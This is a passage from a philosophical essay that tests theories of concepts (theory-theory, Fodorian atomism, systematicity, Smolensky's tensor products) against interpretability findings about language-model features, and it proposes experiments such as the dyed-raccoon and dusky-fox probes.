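The theory-theory predicts that causally deep attributes will outweigh surface ones in a network. It also predicts that a feature will support explanation and counterfactual judgements as well as recognition. Researchers can adapt Keil's stories to test both.

A good pair of stories varies the animal's appearance but keeps its origin the same and the wording nearly the same. For example, vets might dye a raccoon until it looks like a skunk, or wash a raccoon until it stops looking like a skunk. Both stories end with the same sentence, such as "The animal crossed the road", and the researcher measures the raccoon and skunk features at the word "animal". The raccoon feature should be about equally active in both stories if origin matters most, and much weaker in the first if appearance matters most.

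A network could also seem to care about origin because it favours whichever kind the story names first. Changing the order of the words and adding an artefact separates these possibilities:

| Story | Kind by appearance | Kind named first | Kind by theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vets dyed a raccoon to look like a skunk | Skunk | Raccoon | Raccoon |
| What looked like a skunk was a raccoon that vets had dyed | Skunk | Skunk | Raccoon |
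| A worker turned a coffeepot into a bird feeder | Bird feeder | Coffeepot | Bird feeder |

She should use less familiar animals as well, because Keil's raccoon is famous and may appear in the network's training data. She should also measure several layers. People may recognise an animal quickly by its looks and change their minds on reflection, and a network's features could likewise depend more on appearance in early layers and more on origin in later ones.

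To test explanation, the researcher can ask the network why the animal has a stripe, what its young will look like, and whether it would have a stripe if the vets had left it alone. She then replaces the raccoon feature with the skunk feature and asks again. If the feature plays the role the theory-theory describes, the answers should now be that the young will have stripes and that the animal was born with its own. If only the description of the animal's looks changes, the feature probably serves only recognition. She has to replace the feature throughout the story, since attention could otherwise recover the animal's kind from the word "raccoon" near the beginning.

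### Attributes that belong to a kind

Most aeroplanes have wings and most carry passengers, but only having wings seems to be part of being an aeroplane. Hu, van Paridon and Lupyan (2026), in *Failures and Successes to Learn a Core Conceptual Distinction from the Statistics*, tested whether language models draw this distinction. In their study, 84 people rated statements from −3 (completely false) to 3 (completely true). "Airplanes have wings" averaged 2.9, and adding "because they are airplanes" lowered the average only to 2.6. Adding the same phrase to the statement about passengers lowered its average from 1.8 to 0.6.

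The distinction between attributes that belong to a thing's kind and those that are merely common matters here because a system that only counts how often attributes occur should miss it. Six older models, including BERT and GPT-2, mostly missed it. Their vectors for a thing were closer to attributes of the first type, but the difference largely disappeared once Hu and colleagues controlled for how common each attribute was. Under the same control, GPT-3.5 barely separated the two types, while GPT-4, from 2023, separated them clearly.

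Size may not be the only reason for the improvement. Hu and colleagues measured distances between vectors in the older models but asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for ratings, and answering a question uses much more of a model than comparing two vectors does. The comparison between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 is fairer because both models got the same questions. GPT-4's ratings show that it can draw the distinction in its answers, but not whether its aeroplane feature is linked more strongly to wings than to passengers.

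Padmanabhan, Song and Misra (2026), in *Bears, all bears, and some bears*, studied a related distinction in models that take both text and images. They told each model that all bears, bears, or some bears had an invented attribute, then asked whether a particular bear had it. Two of the ten models passed preliminary tests of recognising animals and understanding "all" and "some". Like four-year-old children, both were most likely to extend the attribute to the particular bear after "all bears", less likely after "bears" and least likely after "some bears". Their vectors for "every bear" also grouped with those for "all bears", so the order did not depend only on the wording. This shows that the two models are sensitive to how widely a statement applies, but a model could have that sensitivity without representing why bears share the attribute.

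### Passing attributes from category to member

If birds have a certain hormone, robins presumably have it too. Psychologists call this inference property inheritance, and disagree about whether people make it by consulting a stored hierarchy of categories or by judging similarity. Steven Sloman found in 1998 that people were more willing to extend a new attribute from birds to robins than from birds to penguins, even though they agreed that both were birds.

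Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024), in *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, asked the same question about four small models, the largest with 9 billion parameters. Their prompts had the form "Given that birds are daxable, is it true that robins are daxable?" The invented word stopped the models from relying on known facts. Half of the 4,032 pairs matched a category with one of its members, and the rest matched a category with a non-member. They chose some non-members that were very similar to the category. For example, on a measure based on human judgements, bees are closer to the average bird (0.92) than penguins are (0.82).

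When the researchers used this measure to choose the pairs, the models answered 79 to 85 per cent correctly, so they were sensitive to membership. But their tendency to answer "yes" also rose with similarity (correlations of 0.59 to 0.68).

The researchers then looked for the part of the activations responsible. They used distributed alignment search, which learns to rotate an activation vector so that a few of its new dimensions carry one piece of information, in this case whether the second thing is a kind of the first. They copied those dimensions from one prompt into another and checked whether the answer changed as it should. For instance, copying them from a prompt about birds and robins into one about birds and orchids should turn "no" into "yes". This worked in 80 to 85 per cent of ordinary cases, but in 63 to 67 per cent of cases in a harder set, which had only dissimilar members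 and similar outsiders. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that the models had entangled membership with similarity. The drop was much smaller, from 86–90 to 81–85 per cent, with a second measure of similarity based on how words occur in text, so the degree of entanglement depends on how similarity is measured.

This is weaker evidence against the theory-theory than it may seem, since Sloman's human participants also relied on similarity. More importantly, nothing indicates whether being daxable is more like having a hormone or like having been painted, and someone reasoning from a theory should draw different inferences in the two cases. People expect bears and whales to share details of anatomy because both are mammals, but they may expect tigers and eagles to share a way of hunting. A better test would ask about both anatomical and behavioral attributes for the same pairs of animals. If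 the models used a single fixed measure of similarity, their answers would barely change from one type of attribute to the other.

### Three kinds of understanding

The studies so far mostly concern answers or single links between categories. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) look for something closer to a theory inside the network and distinguish three tiers of understanding.

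The first tier is conceptual understanding, in which a feature unites the different ways a thing can appear, as the Golden Gate Bridge latent does for names, descriptions and pictures. The second tier is understanding of the state of the world, in which the network connects features into facts. For example, an MLP layer might respond to the bridge feature by adding the direction for "in San Francisco". Some networks also track changing facts, as Othello-GPT does with its board. The third tier is principled understanding, which requires a circuit, a group of components that together carry out a general procedure, so the network no longer needs to store each case.

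Their main example of the third tier is a tiny transformer that Neel Nanda and colleagues trained to add numbers modulo 113, which means subtracting 113 whenever the sum reaches it. So 55 + 71 is 13. The network first memorised its training examples and failed on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100 per cent. By then, it was treating each number as a rotation around a circle and scoring every possible answer c roughly as follows:

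score(c) = Σₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

Here a and b are the numbers to add, and k takes five different whole-number values. For the right answer, every cosine is 1. A wrong answer can give a cosine close to 1 for one value of k, but not for all five. For instance, an answer 56 places off gives 0.998 with k = 2 but almost −1 with k = 1.

The researchers switched off this circuit, and separately everything except this circuit, at different points in training. They found that it had formed gradually before the jump in accuracy, which came when a penalty on large weights removed the memorised answers. Alison Gopnik and Andrew Meltzoff, who defend the theory-theory, hold that children replace their theories by the same process as scientists. Laurence and Margolis object that nobody understands how scientists do it. In this small network, by contrast, researchers could follow the change step by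 step. But modular addition involves no causes or hidden natures, so the example shows that a network can learn a principle, but not whether it can learn a causal theory.

### Whether a patchwork can be a theory

Large models rarely rely on a single circuit. Beckmann and Queloz describe "parallel mechanisms", in which several partial methods contribute to the same answer. When Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59, one route estimates that the sum is near 92, and another computes that it ends in 5. Together they favour 95. For the question of which sport Michael Jordan plays, one route promotes sports in general and another promotes basketball. Even Othello-GPT seems to build its representation of the board partly from local rules, including some that apply only when a player has just played on a certain square.

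A network may also contain a general principle that other mechanisms override. In some models, researchers found a circuit that follows the logical form of an argument, yet the models were still less likely to accept a valid argument if its premises were implausible. A network could contain the principle that origin determines an animal's kind and still call the dyed raccoon a skunk, because its associations with stripes and smell affected the answer more. A wrong answer in the raccoon test would therefore not prove that the network lacks the principle.

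Beckmann and Queloz argue that understanding need not rest on simple principles. People need such principles because they can't keep a thousand separate rules in mind at once, whereas a language model can. This is plausible for understanding in general, but the theory-theory also requires each concept to have a role in a body of beliefs. If a network had one rule for what raccoons eat and another for what their young look like, each with its own way of detecting raccoons, no single thing in the network would have the role of the concept of a raccoon.

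In *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, Budding (2025) discusses a test that could settle such cases. The philosopher Martin Davies proposed in 1990 that a system tacitly knows a rule only if one internal mechanism, a causal common factor, causes all the transitions that fit the rule. Suppose that two networks both answer "Paris" to many differently worded questions about the Eiffel Tower, but one has memorised each answer separately and the other processes all the questions through a shared state. Their answers are identical, but changing the shared state would alter all of them, whereas changing one memorised answer would not affect the others. Budding's main evidence that language models have common factors comes from Kevin Meng and colleagues, who edited a model's weights so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and found that the change carried over to paraphrases.

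By this standard, a patchwork of rules can count as a theory if the rules work through a shared state. Othello-GPT may use many local rules to work out who holds a square, but when researchers changed its representation of who held a square, its predicted moves changed to match. In the raccoon test, if the network has a theory, replacing one feature should change its answers about diet, young and insides together. If only one answer changes, the network has a collection of facts about raccoons. Intermediate results are likely, and they would not make the network very different from people. Gelman reports that children aged six to eight who learn that a characteristic is inborn do not conclude that it can't change, although essentialism is supposed to include both ideas.

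A shared state might still not depend on the theory for its identity. To test this, a researcher could train a model on text in which raccoons hatch from eggs and have gills, and check that its explanations change accordingly. If the same direction were still active on the same animals and still steered the model towards raccoons, the feature would have persisted through a large change in the theory, and something other than the theory would have to explain why it is a raccoon feature.

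## Testing whether features are atoms without structure

An atomist would not be surprised if a raccoon feature did survive retraining on false stories about raccoons. Jerry Fodor helped to revive the definitional theory in 1963, but spent much of his later career defending atomism, the view that most single-word concepts have no internal structure. In a 1998 book, he argued that DOG means dog because a law connects dogs with occurrences of DOG in the mind, whatever the thinker believes about dogs.

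*Atomism, pluralism, and conceptual content* defines atomism as the thesis that a concept's relations to other concepts play no part in making it the concept it is. These relations include containment and inference, so COW need not contain ANIMAL, and someone could have WATCH without being disposed to infer that a watch has a battery. Phrases still have structure. BROWN COW contains COW, but COW is the same concept there as anywhere else. Atomists usually add that causal links to the world determine what a concept refers to. This is a separate claim, so a researcher could accept that a feature is an atom but reject Fodor's account of what gives it its content.

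*How to Acquire a Concept* (Margolis 1998) compares a concept to a labelled file. On most theories, a file gets the label "cat" because of its entries, which might mention fur and animals. Fodor thinks the label depends on how the file is connected to cats, so it could stay the same even if all the entries were different. In a network, the entries would correspond to the other features that a cat feature activates and the words it makes more likely.

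### The disjunction problem

The simplest causal theory holds that a representation means whatever causes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* describes several causes of DOG that a better theory would have to exclude. Each has a rough counterpart in a language model:

| Unwanted cause of DOG in a mind | Counterpart in a language model |
|---|---|
| A fox in poor light | A description of a fox that could easily be of a dog |
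| Electrodes in the brain | Steering |
| The question "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?" | The same question in a prompt |
| The dog's image on the retina | The word "dog" |

If foxes in poor light reliably cause DOG, the simple theory gives no reason to think that DOG means *dog* rather than *dog or fox in poor light*. If it means the second, someone who takes a fox in poor light for a dog has made no mistake. Fodor called this the disjunction problem. A researcher who labels a feature by reading the texts that activate it faces the same problem, because the texts alone don't show which activations are errors.

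The problem also affects comparisons between models. As models get larger, they seem to represent more of the same inputs as similar, and a well-known 2024 paper suggested that they are converging on the structure of reality. In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) object that such correlations cannot determine what a feature represents. Even if two models represented exactly the same photographs as similar, we still wouldn't know whether the feature they share represents only dogs or both dogs and dusky foxes. Landau and Keren also cite later work in which many of the reported similarities disappeared after a correction for chance matches, which become more common as models grow.

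One reply is to count only the causes that operate in normal conditions, such as good light. That excludes foxes seen at dusk, but not the image on the retina, which causes DOG in good light too. It also doesn't explain why the concept means *dog* instead of *dog in good light*, or why it keeps its meaning in poor light.

### Asymmetric dependence

Fodor's own solution starts from the idea that foxes cause DOG only because dogs do. On his theory, DOG means *dog* if three conditions hold:

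1. It is a law that dogs cause DOG.
2. Anything else that causes DOG does so only because dogs do, and the link from dogs does not depend on the other link in turn.
3. This dependence holds at a single time, regardless of which link came first.

The third condition rules out cases like Pavlov's dogs. A bell made them salivate only because food already did, but salivation does not mean *food*. The bell's effect depends on the food's effect only historically, and Fodor requires a dependence that holds now. If dogs stopped causing DOG now, foxes would have to stop too, but dogs would go on causing DOG if foxes stopped. The question about Fido depends on dogs in the same way, since it brings DOG to mind only because DOG is the concept that dogs cause.

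Suppose that a feature in an image model is active on photographs of dogs and of foxes at dusk. A researcher could retrain one copy of the model until the foxes no longer activate the feature, and another copy until the dogs no longer do. There are four possible results:

| Dog link after the fox link is broken | Fox link after the dog link is broken | What the feature means on Fodor's theory |
|---|---|---|
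| Survives | Fails | Dogs |
| Fails | Survives | Foxes at dusk |
| Survives | Survives | Neither dogs alone nor foxes alone |
| Fails | Fails | Disputed |

The last row is like jade. People once could not tell the minerals jadeite and nephrite apart, so neither could have stopped causing the concept JADE unless the other did too. Margolis takes this lack of asymmetry as a sign that JADE applies to both minerals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the link from jade in general to JADE also depends on the links from the two minerals, so Fodor's conditions give JADE no content.

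Retraining is a weak test. The theory concerns what would happen now if one link broke and everything else stayed the same, but retraining takes many steps and can unintentionally change other links. Training the feature to ignore dogs might turn it into a fox feature, and then the fox link would wrongly look independent of the dog link. The researcher should make the smallest change that breaks each link and check that the feature's effects on the rest of the network have not changed.

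She could instead leave the weights alone and block the routes by which photographs activate the feature. If dogs and dusky foxes both activate it through an earlier feature for a doglike outline, blocking that earlier feature breaks both links and doesn't show which depends on the other. Worse, Fodor's conditions then favour the outline as the content, because breaking the outline's link also breaks the dogs' link, while a change in how dogs look could break the dogs' link and leave the outline's intact. Fodor knew of this objection. A realistic dog feature would have many routes, for faces, tails and so on, and breaking any one of them would leave the others working, so no link would be fundamental and the theory would again assign no content.

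### Correcting a mistake

Margolis suggests a sign of asymmetric dependence that is easier to test. Someone who applies the concept CAT to a skunk made up to look like a cat will stop once she learns what it is. A researcher can give a language model the same sort of correction. She writes a passage in which a reddish animal with pointed ears crosses a yard at dusk, then adds that a neighbour's torch showed it was a fox or, in a second version, a dog. Both versions end with "The animal stopped." The researcher measures the dog feature at "animal" in that last sentence, because the model processes text from left to right and the correction can't change its activations on earlier words.

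If the feature was active before the correction and is active after it only in the dog version, it probably represents dogs and had misrepresented the fox. If it is active in both versions, "dogs and foxes" is probably a better label. The feature might just follow the last animal word. She can check this with a third version: "It was a dog, though it looked exactly like a fox." This test separates errors from correct applications, as the theory was meant to do, but it doesn't measure dependence between laws.

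Steering raises a further difficulty for Fodor's theory. Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa pointed out in 1994 that well-placed electrodes could produce DOG whether or not dogs did, which violates the second condition. Researchers steer a network by adding a feature's vector to its activations, and this works just as well if dogs have stopped activating the feature. Read strictly, the theory therefore gives no content to any feature that researchers can steer.

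Robert Rupert's best test theory (1999) avoids this by counting only what a thinker has actually encountered. On this theory, a concept for a natural kind refers to the kind that most reliably activates it. Suppose a feature was active on 90 of the 100 dog passages a model has processed, and on 300 of the 1,000 fox passages. Foxes caused more of its activations, but it refers to dogs because they activated it 90 per cent of the time and foxes only 30 per cent. These percentages measure the feature's sensitivity to each animal, which the theory uses to determine what the feature represents as well as how well it detects it.

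Critics also ask why foxes' ability to trigger DOG should depend on dogs' ability to trigger it. Answering that people mistake foxes for dogs assumes that DOG already means *dog*, which the theory was supposed to explain. Training adjusted the weights to respond to dogs, and dusky foxes happen to look similar enough to trigger the same response. This explains the dependence without mentioning meaning, but the dependence is historical, which the third condition excludes. Once training is over, the weights would respond to dusky foxes even if dogs had never existed.

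On other theories, what a state represents depends on its history. Ruth Millikan holds that a state represents what it has the function of responding to, and Landau and Keren follow Nicholas Shea in allowing learning as well as evolution to create such functions. If a language model developed the feature because it helped to predict words such as "barked" in text about dogs, then the feature represents dogs, and its activity on a fox is an error. An atomist can accept this, as Millikan does, but then nobody can work out a feature's content from the weights alone. Donald Davidson imagined lightning creating an exact copy of a person, the Swampman, with the same internal organisation but no history. On Shea's account, the Swampman's states would lack settled content until it had begun to learn. The same would apply to a network whose weights arose by accident, even if it behaved exactly like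 a trained one.

### How text could connect a feature to dogs

Dogs affect a text-only model only indirectly, through people who write about them, and this writing activates the feature. The word "dog" is therefore an intermediate cause, like the image on the retina when a person sees a dog, and is a plausible candidate for what the feature represents. Rupert's theory has trouble with a similar case. A child may think of pigs more reliably when someone asks "What animal goes 'oink, oink'?" than when she sees a pig, and the theory would then imply that her concept refers to the question. A feature that also responds to descriptions of dogs and to words for them in other languages is clearly not just about one word, but everything that activates it is still text.

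Grindrod observes that language models seem to capture a word's meaning through its closeness to other words, whereas many philosophers would expect meaning to depend on a relation to the world. This matters most for atomists, because they can't use relations between concepts to replace a missing relation to the world.

Hilary Putnam's elm example suggests a possible link. Putnam could not tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still referred to elms because he could rely on people who knew the difference. Margolis calls this a deference-based sustaining mechanism. A sustaining mechanism is whatever keeps a concept connected to the things it refers to. Here it consists of knowing that elms are called "elms" and being ready to rely on an expert. Fodor compared the expert to litmus paper, since a person can tell elms from beeches by consulting a botanist, just as she can tell acids from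 bases by using litmus paper.

Language models can partly rely on experts in this way. Some of the people who wrote their training text could recognise elms, and a researcher can test whether a model defers by adding a botanist's report that the tree in a passage is really a beech. If the elm feature switches off and a beech feature comes on, the model's use of the concept depends to some extent on experts. But Putnam could take a botanist to the tree, whereas a text-only model needs somebody else to have looked at it. Models that also take images have a more direct link to trees. For text-only models, deference seems the best option, and it is compatible with atomism because it relies on other people's concepts rather than the model's own.

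### How anyone could acquire an atom

Atomism seems to imply that concepts are innate. Rule and Piantadosi (2025), in *The End of Radical Concept Nativism*, trace several versions of Fodor's argument for this. In the basic version, learning a concept means forming and testing hypotheses about it. A learner could state a hypothesis about BACHELOR using UNMARRIED and MAN, if those were its parts. But DOG has no parts, so she would need DOG itself to state the right hypothesis, and would have to possess the concept before she learned it. If most single-word concepts are atoms, then even CARBURETOR must be innate. Fodor admitted in 1981 that he was not convinced, but in 2008 he extended the argument to complex concepts such as GREEN OR TRIANGULAR.

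Fodor's 1998 book proposed instead that a person acquires a concept when her mind becomes "locked" to a property, without testing hypotheses. Stainton and Viger (2000) explain why this raises what Fodor called the doorknob/DOORKNOB problem. If locking is a brute causal process, it is puzzling that people get DOORKNOB from doorknobs and not, say, from pickles. They draw a comparison with antibodies, which match particular bacteria but can come from a mother's milk or an injection as well as from the bacteria. Fodor answered that being a doorknob just is being the kind of thing whose typical examples cause minds like ours to acquire DOORKNOB. He did not extend this answer to natural kinds such as gold.

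Stainton and Viger doubt that Fodor can keep his atomism while denying that the concept of a doorknob is innate. If one experience triggers the concept, it was already innate. If the learner acquires it by repeatedly applying it to doorknobs, she must have had it the first time. She might instead start with a brain structure that has no content and gradually acquires some, but they argue that this structure could become part of thoughts only within a system whose other members already had content. Acquiring one concept would then require having others, which would contradict Fodor's formulation of atomism, on which having one concept never requires having another. This is compatible with the weaker claim that a concept's identity doesn't depend on other concepts.

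Margolis argues that people can learn atomic concepts. On his account, a child who sees bees notices their shape, colour and way of moving, and stores this information with a new mental symbol. She also assumes that bees share a hidden nature that causes these attributes. The information and the assumption make bees activate the symbol, so she has acquired the concept BEE. Her beliefs about bees keep the symbol connected to bees, but she could replace them all without changing the concept.

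Part of his evidence comes from an experiment by Ellen Markman and Jean Hutchinson with two- and three-year-olds. They showed the children a tennis shoe, for example, and asked them to find another one that was the same. The children chose a high-heeled shoe over a foot no more often than chance. When the experimenters called the first picture "a kind of dax" and asked for another dax, the children chose the thing of the same kind 83 per cent of the time. A new word thus seems to prompt children to look for a kind, which they would need to do to attach a new symbol to one.

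Margolis's account makes atomism harder to test in a network. If a bird feature adds up evidence from features for feathers, wings and song, it looks like a prototype, but an atomist can say that the sum is only its sustaining mechanism. A researcher can remove these inputs one at a time. If the bird feature still responds to birds after each removal, no single input is essential to it, as atomism predicts. If removing one input disables the feature, that input might be part of the concept or just an important part of the mechanism. If only removing all the inputs at once disables the feature, that isn't evidence against atomism, because every atom needs some mechanism.

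### What training shows about innateness

Networks acquire features during training that they did not have before, but this may not refute Fodor. Rule and Piantadosi point out that a network's design fixes in advance which weight settings are possible, and training only selects among them. A follower of Fodor could call this choosing among built-in hypotheses, but that makes innateness a very weak notion. Susan Carey has objected that if possessing a concept only means having the potential to develop it, everyone agrees that all concepts are innate.

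Training also doesn't fit the first step of Fodor's argument. It compares the model's predictions with real text and adjusts the weights to reduce the error, so the model doesn't already need a dog feature to state a hypothesis about dogs. Error reduction also explains why text about dogs produces a dog feature and text about pickles does not, since a dog feature reduces errors mainly on text about dogs. Networks can also acquire features by something like an injection. Copying a trained model's weights into an untrained model of the same design gives the second model a dog feature without it having processed any text.

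Rule and Piantadosi make a more general case against Fodor. They argue that human minds can already express every possible computation in principle, so learning can't add to this power. But because memory is limited, learning can still let a mind express concepts it couldn't before. If a mind can combine at most five symbols, it can't express a concept that needs six until it has stored two groups of three under new names.

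They also propose treating the possession of a concept c as a matter of degree:

possession of c = T(c) − R(c)

T(c) is the total information needed to specify the concept, and R(c) is the information the learner still has to get from her surroundings to represent it. One example is the text of *The Hobbit*, which contains about 587,000 bits. An ordinary word processor possesses almost none of this information, because someone has to type in the whole text. A program with 19 unlabelled buttons, each of which inserts one chapter, needs only the order in which to press them, or log₂(19!) ≈ 57 bits. It already possesses the other 586,943 bits. On this measure, training counts as learning whenever it reduces the information a network needs from a prompt.

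This is a reasonable account of how much work remains for a learner, but it doesn't explain what makes a concept be about dogs. Successful training also doesn't show that features are atoms, since a network could equally have built its dog feature out of earlier ones. Human learning may work differently. Networks show only that a system can acquire new representations without first using them to state hypotheses.

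### The strong feature hypothesis

Interpretability researchers also use the word "atom", but for a direction in a network's activations. Smith, a Google DeepMind researcher whose 2024 essay Grindrod cites, distinguishes a weak and a strong hypothesis about such directions. The weak hypothesis is that networks represent many things as directions, and Smith thinks the evidence supports it well. The strong hypothesis is that networks represent everything this way. Researchers often also assume that each direction has a single meaning that people can understand on its own. If the strong hypothesis and this assumption were both true, a large enough catalogue of features would completely describe a model, and researchers could hope to make the model safe by checking every entry.

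One of Smith's objections is that some directions may only make sense inside a computation. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, and a network might have something similar. The counter need not correspond to anything in the input or output, so reading the texts that activate it would tell a researcher little. Counters are also difficult for Fodor, because nothing in the world causes them the way dogs cause DOG. Causal theorists usually accept that this is also true of logical and mathematical concepts. They claim only that a causal link is sufficient for content, so other concepts may get their content from their role in reasoning.

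Smith also discusses Dennett's point that a system can know something without representing it explicitly, as with the chess computer and its queen. A bacterium pursues reproduction effectively without representing it as a goal. The strong hypothesis rules out such tacit knowledge, but Fodor's atomism allows it. Atomism is about what gives a representation its content, and doesn't require every piece of knowledge to have its own representation.

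A longer catalogue may not help much either. With enough latents, an SAE could give every activation in its data its own latent. Smith compares this to a character in a Jorge Luis Borges story who gives each number a separate name, and so loses the system that makes numbers useful. Even an accurate entry may explain little. For example, we can't tell from "it has an Arabic feature" whether the model recognises Arabic only by its alphabet or also by its grammar.

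Smith challenges atomism most directly by suggesting that a feature's meaning is its use in the network, and may vary from one circuit to another. In small models, Smith found latents that tracked whether a noun was singular or plural in sentences with relative clauses, but seemed to have narrower meanings in the texts that activated them most. An atomist could reply that the latents meant the same thing throughout and that those texts were unrepresentative. Either view could be right, so a researcher should test such a latent on ordinary examples in several circuits before deciding that its meaning varies.

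### Flat dictionaries

Grindrod suggests that the way researchers build SAEs fits atomism better than it fits the view that features are the parts of word meanings. A language model labels each latent separately, so the result is a flat dictionary. This dictionary shows little about how its entries are related and does not guarantee that any of them are basic.

Grindrod's example is the word "growing" in the phrase "growing grim about the mouth", from the opening of *Moby-Dick*. Only four latents in Bricken and colleagues' dictionary contributed noticeably. One responds to forms of "grow", another to the ending "-ing", a third to words that predict "me" or "myself", and the last to verbs connected with the body. The first seems to carry nearly all of the word's meaning, so the four are not much like the parts of a definition. Randomly sampled latents from Gemma-2-2B were also very specific,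 including ones for salt, roofs and air conditioning.

But a dictionary can be flat because nobody recorded the relations between its entries. A standard SAE has no component for storing them, and a tool that labels one latent at a time will not find them. Flatness is therefore poor evidence that the model's features are unrelated. Grindrod, who is not an atomist, uses the argument only against treating features as the building blocks of meaning.

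Atomism allows a latent to have parts. Researchers have found that some latents split into others, but this would refute atomism only if the smaller pieces had contents of their own and these made the original the concept it was. Rule and Piantadosi argue that every concept must have some computational structure, since DOG and CAT could not otherwise differ inside the mind, but they accept that the pieces may not be concepts. A computer stores the letter "a" as a string of bits, none of which is a letter. An atomist can likewise accept that a feature's direction is a list of thousands of numbers.

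Even if a latent never splits and has no parts, atomism could be false of it, because its content could depend on its link to another feature. For example, a researcher might cut a dog latent's link to an animal feature and find that dogs still activate the latent as reliably as before, but that the model no longer corrects itself about foxes and the latent now only helps it describe fur. If the latent stopped representing dogs whenever she cut the link, its content would depend on that link.

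## Deciding whether features are parts of larger concepts

A dog latent might be linked to an animal feature or, on the Containment Model, contain one. To decide which, we need a way to tell when a vector has parts. The word "cow" is plainly part of the phrase "brown cow", but nobody can point to the stretch of numbers in a vector that means *cow*. Philosophers began arguing about this in the late 1980s, when neural networks were tiny, and most of their arguments also apply to SAE latents.

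### The systematicity argument

Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, observed that people who can think one thought can also think certain related thoughts. For instance, anyone who understands "the octopus ate the fish" also understands "the fish ate the octopus" (an example from Vegner, de Souza and colleagues, 2025, *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*). Fodor and Pylyshyn called this systematicity and explained it by saying that the two thoughts have the same constituents. Someone who has the three concepts and can combine them in one order can also combine them in the other. A tourist who has memorised whole sentences from a phrasebook, however, may know one sentence and not the other.

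The argument from systematicity assumes less than the argument from productivity, which relies on the idealisation that people could think infinitely many thoughts (Woydt, Wüst and colleagues, 2025, *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*). Systematicity requires only that nobody's abilities are "punctuate", meaning that nobody is limited to a single isolated thought.

Fodor and Pylyshyn also held that mental processes respond to structure. A person can infer A from "A and B" whatever A and B are. In a simple network, one unit might stand for "A and B" and excite another unit that stands for A. The first unit doesn't contain the second, even though its label contains the letter A. Similarly, we can't tell from the label "blue square" whether a latent has a part that means *blue*.

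They allowed that a network could run a symbolic system, as a computer's circuits run a program, but argued that a network without structured representations would be systematic only by luck. Vegner and colleagues complain that researchers who take up this challenge usually test only behaviour. A popular test called SCAN asks models to translate commands such as "jump opposite left and walk thrice" into sequences of actions, but other researchers found that simple tricks were enough to do well on it. Failure is also hard to interpret, because a model may have systematic representations in one component but lose their benefit in another.

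In 2023, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni presented a small network, trained to work out the rules of made-up languages from a few examples, as an answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn. Woydt and colleagues re-examined it and found that 179 of the 200 validation languages used combinations of rules that had already occurred in training, with only the words changed. In its worst test language, the network answered only 41 per cent of the queries correctly, and it seemed to confuse a word for "twice" with a word for "thrice". This is a fair criticism of that network, but much larger language models may behave differently, and neither result shows how any model represents an octopus eating a fish.

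### Smolensky's tensor products

The simplest way to represent the sentence in a vector is to add the vectors for "octopus", "ate" and "fish". This loses the order, because the sum is the same whichever animal does the eating. Paul Smolensky's solution was to multiply each item, or filler, by a vector for its role before adding:

T = Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ

Here fᵢ is the vector for a filler, such as the octopus, and rᵢ is the vector for its role, such as the eater. The tensor product fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ is a table that contains every number in fᵢ multiplied by every number in rᵢ.

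Suppose that the octopus is (1, 0), the fish is (0, 1), the eater role is (0.6, 0.8) and the eaten role is (0.8, −0.6). The octopus as eater gives a table with the rows (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 0). The fish as eaten gives the rows (0, 0) and (0.8, −0.6). Adding them gives

| | |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 | −0.6 |

To find the eater, we take the dot product of each row with the eater role. The top row gives 0.36 + 0.64 = 1 and the bottom row gives 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, so the answer is (1, 0), the octopus. Using the eaten role instead gives (0, 1), the fish. If the fish had eaten the octopus, the two rows would be swapped, and the eater role would give the fish.

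This recovery is exact because the two role vectors are perpendicular and have length 1. In *Tensor Product "Variable Binding" and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, a set of lecture slides on Smolensky's 1990 paper, Penn adds that recovery is also possible with a different learning method if the vectors are only linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others.

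### Whether summed vectors contain their parts

Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied in 1990 that a tensor product doesn't really have constituents. Aydede (1997), in *Language of Thought*, quotes their condition that one expression is a classical constituent of another only if "the first is tokened whenever the second is tokened". The Containment Model has the same requirement. In the table above, the octopus's vector (1, 0) appears nowhere. Fodor and McLaughlin concluded that the table may represent a structure, as a description of a house represents its rooms, without having that structure itself. They also argued that something that isn't there can't cause anything, so no process could respond to the octopus in the table.

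Aydede answers that nobody knows whether a process can respond to structure in this indirect form, and that Fodor and McLaughlin treated the matter as obvious instead of arguing for it. David Chalmers claimed in 1990 to have trained a network that responded to such structure. Aydede thinks that if networks like this succeed, they have a language of thought after all, because how a system stores its constituents is a detail of implementation. *Connectionist Languages of Thought* also defends Fodor and Pylyshyn's conclusion against the supposed counterexamples, but rejects their original argument for it.

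A looser sense of "part" seems more useful for networks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a no-left-turn sign. Its shape, colours and arrow each recur on many other signs and contribute roughly the same meaning every time, even though they are not separate pieces.

Fodor and McLaughlin's objection still has some force, because any vector can be written as a sum in infinitely many ways. For example, (3, 4) is (3, 0) + (0, 4), but it is also (1, 1) + (2, 3). Some of these sums do correspond to additions the model performed, since a transformer adds vectors to its residual stream. But we can't tell from the total alone which vectors were added. If later layers treat (3, 4) as a single thing, the way it was produced gives us little reason to say that it still has parts.

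### A three-step test

These arguments suggest a test with three steps for whether some candidate components are parts of a representation:

1. The components add up to the activation, or close to it.
2. A simple calculation, of the kind that a later layer could perform, recovers each component from the sum.
3. Later layers use each component separately, so that changing one changes only what depends on it.

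An SAE is trained to satisfy the first requirement, so satisfying it is weak evidence. For the second, the natural calculation is a dot product with the component's direction:

dᵢ · x = aᵢ + Σ aⱼ(dᵢ · dⱼ)

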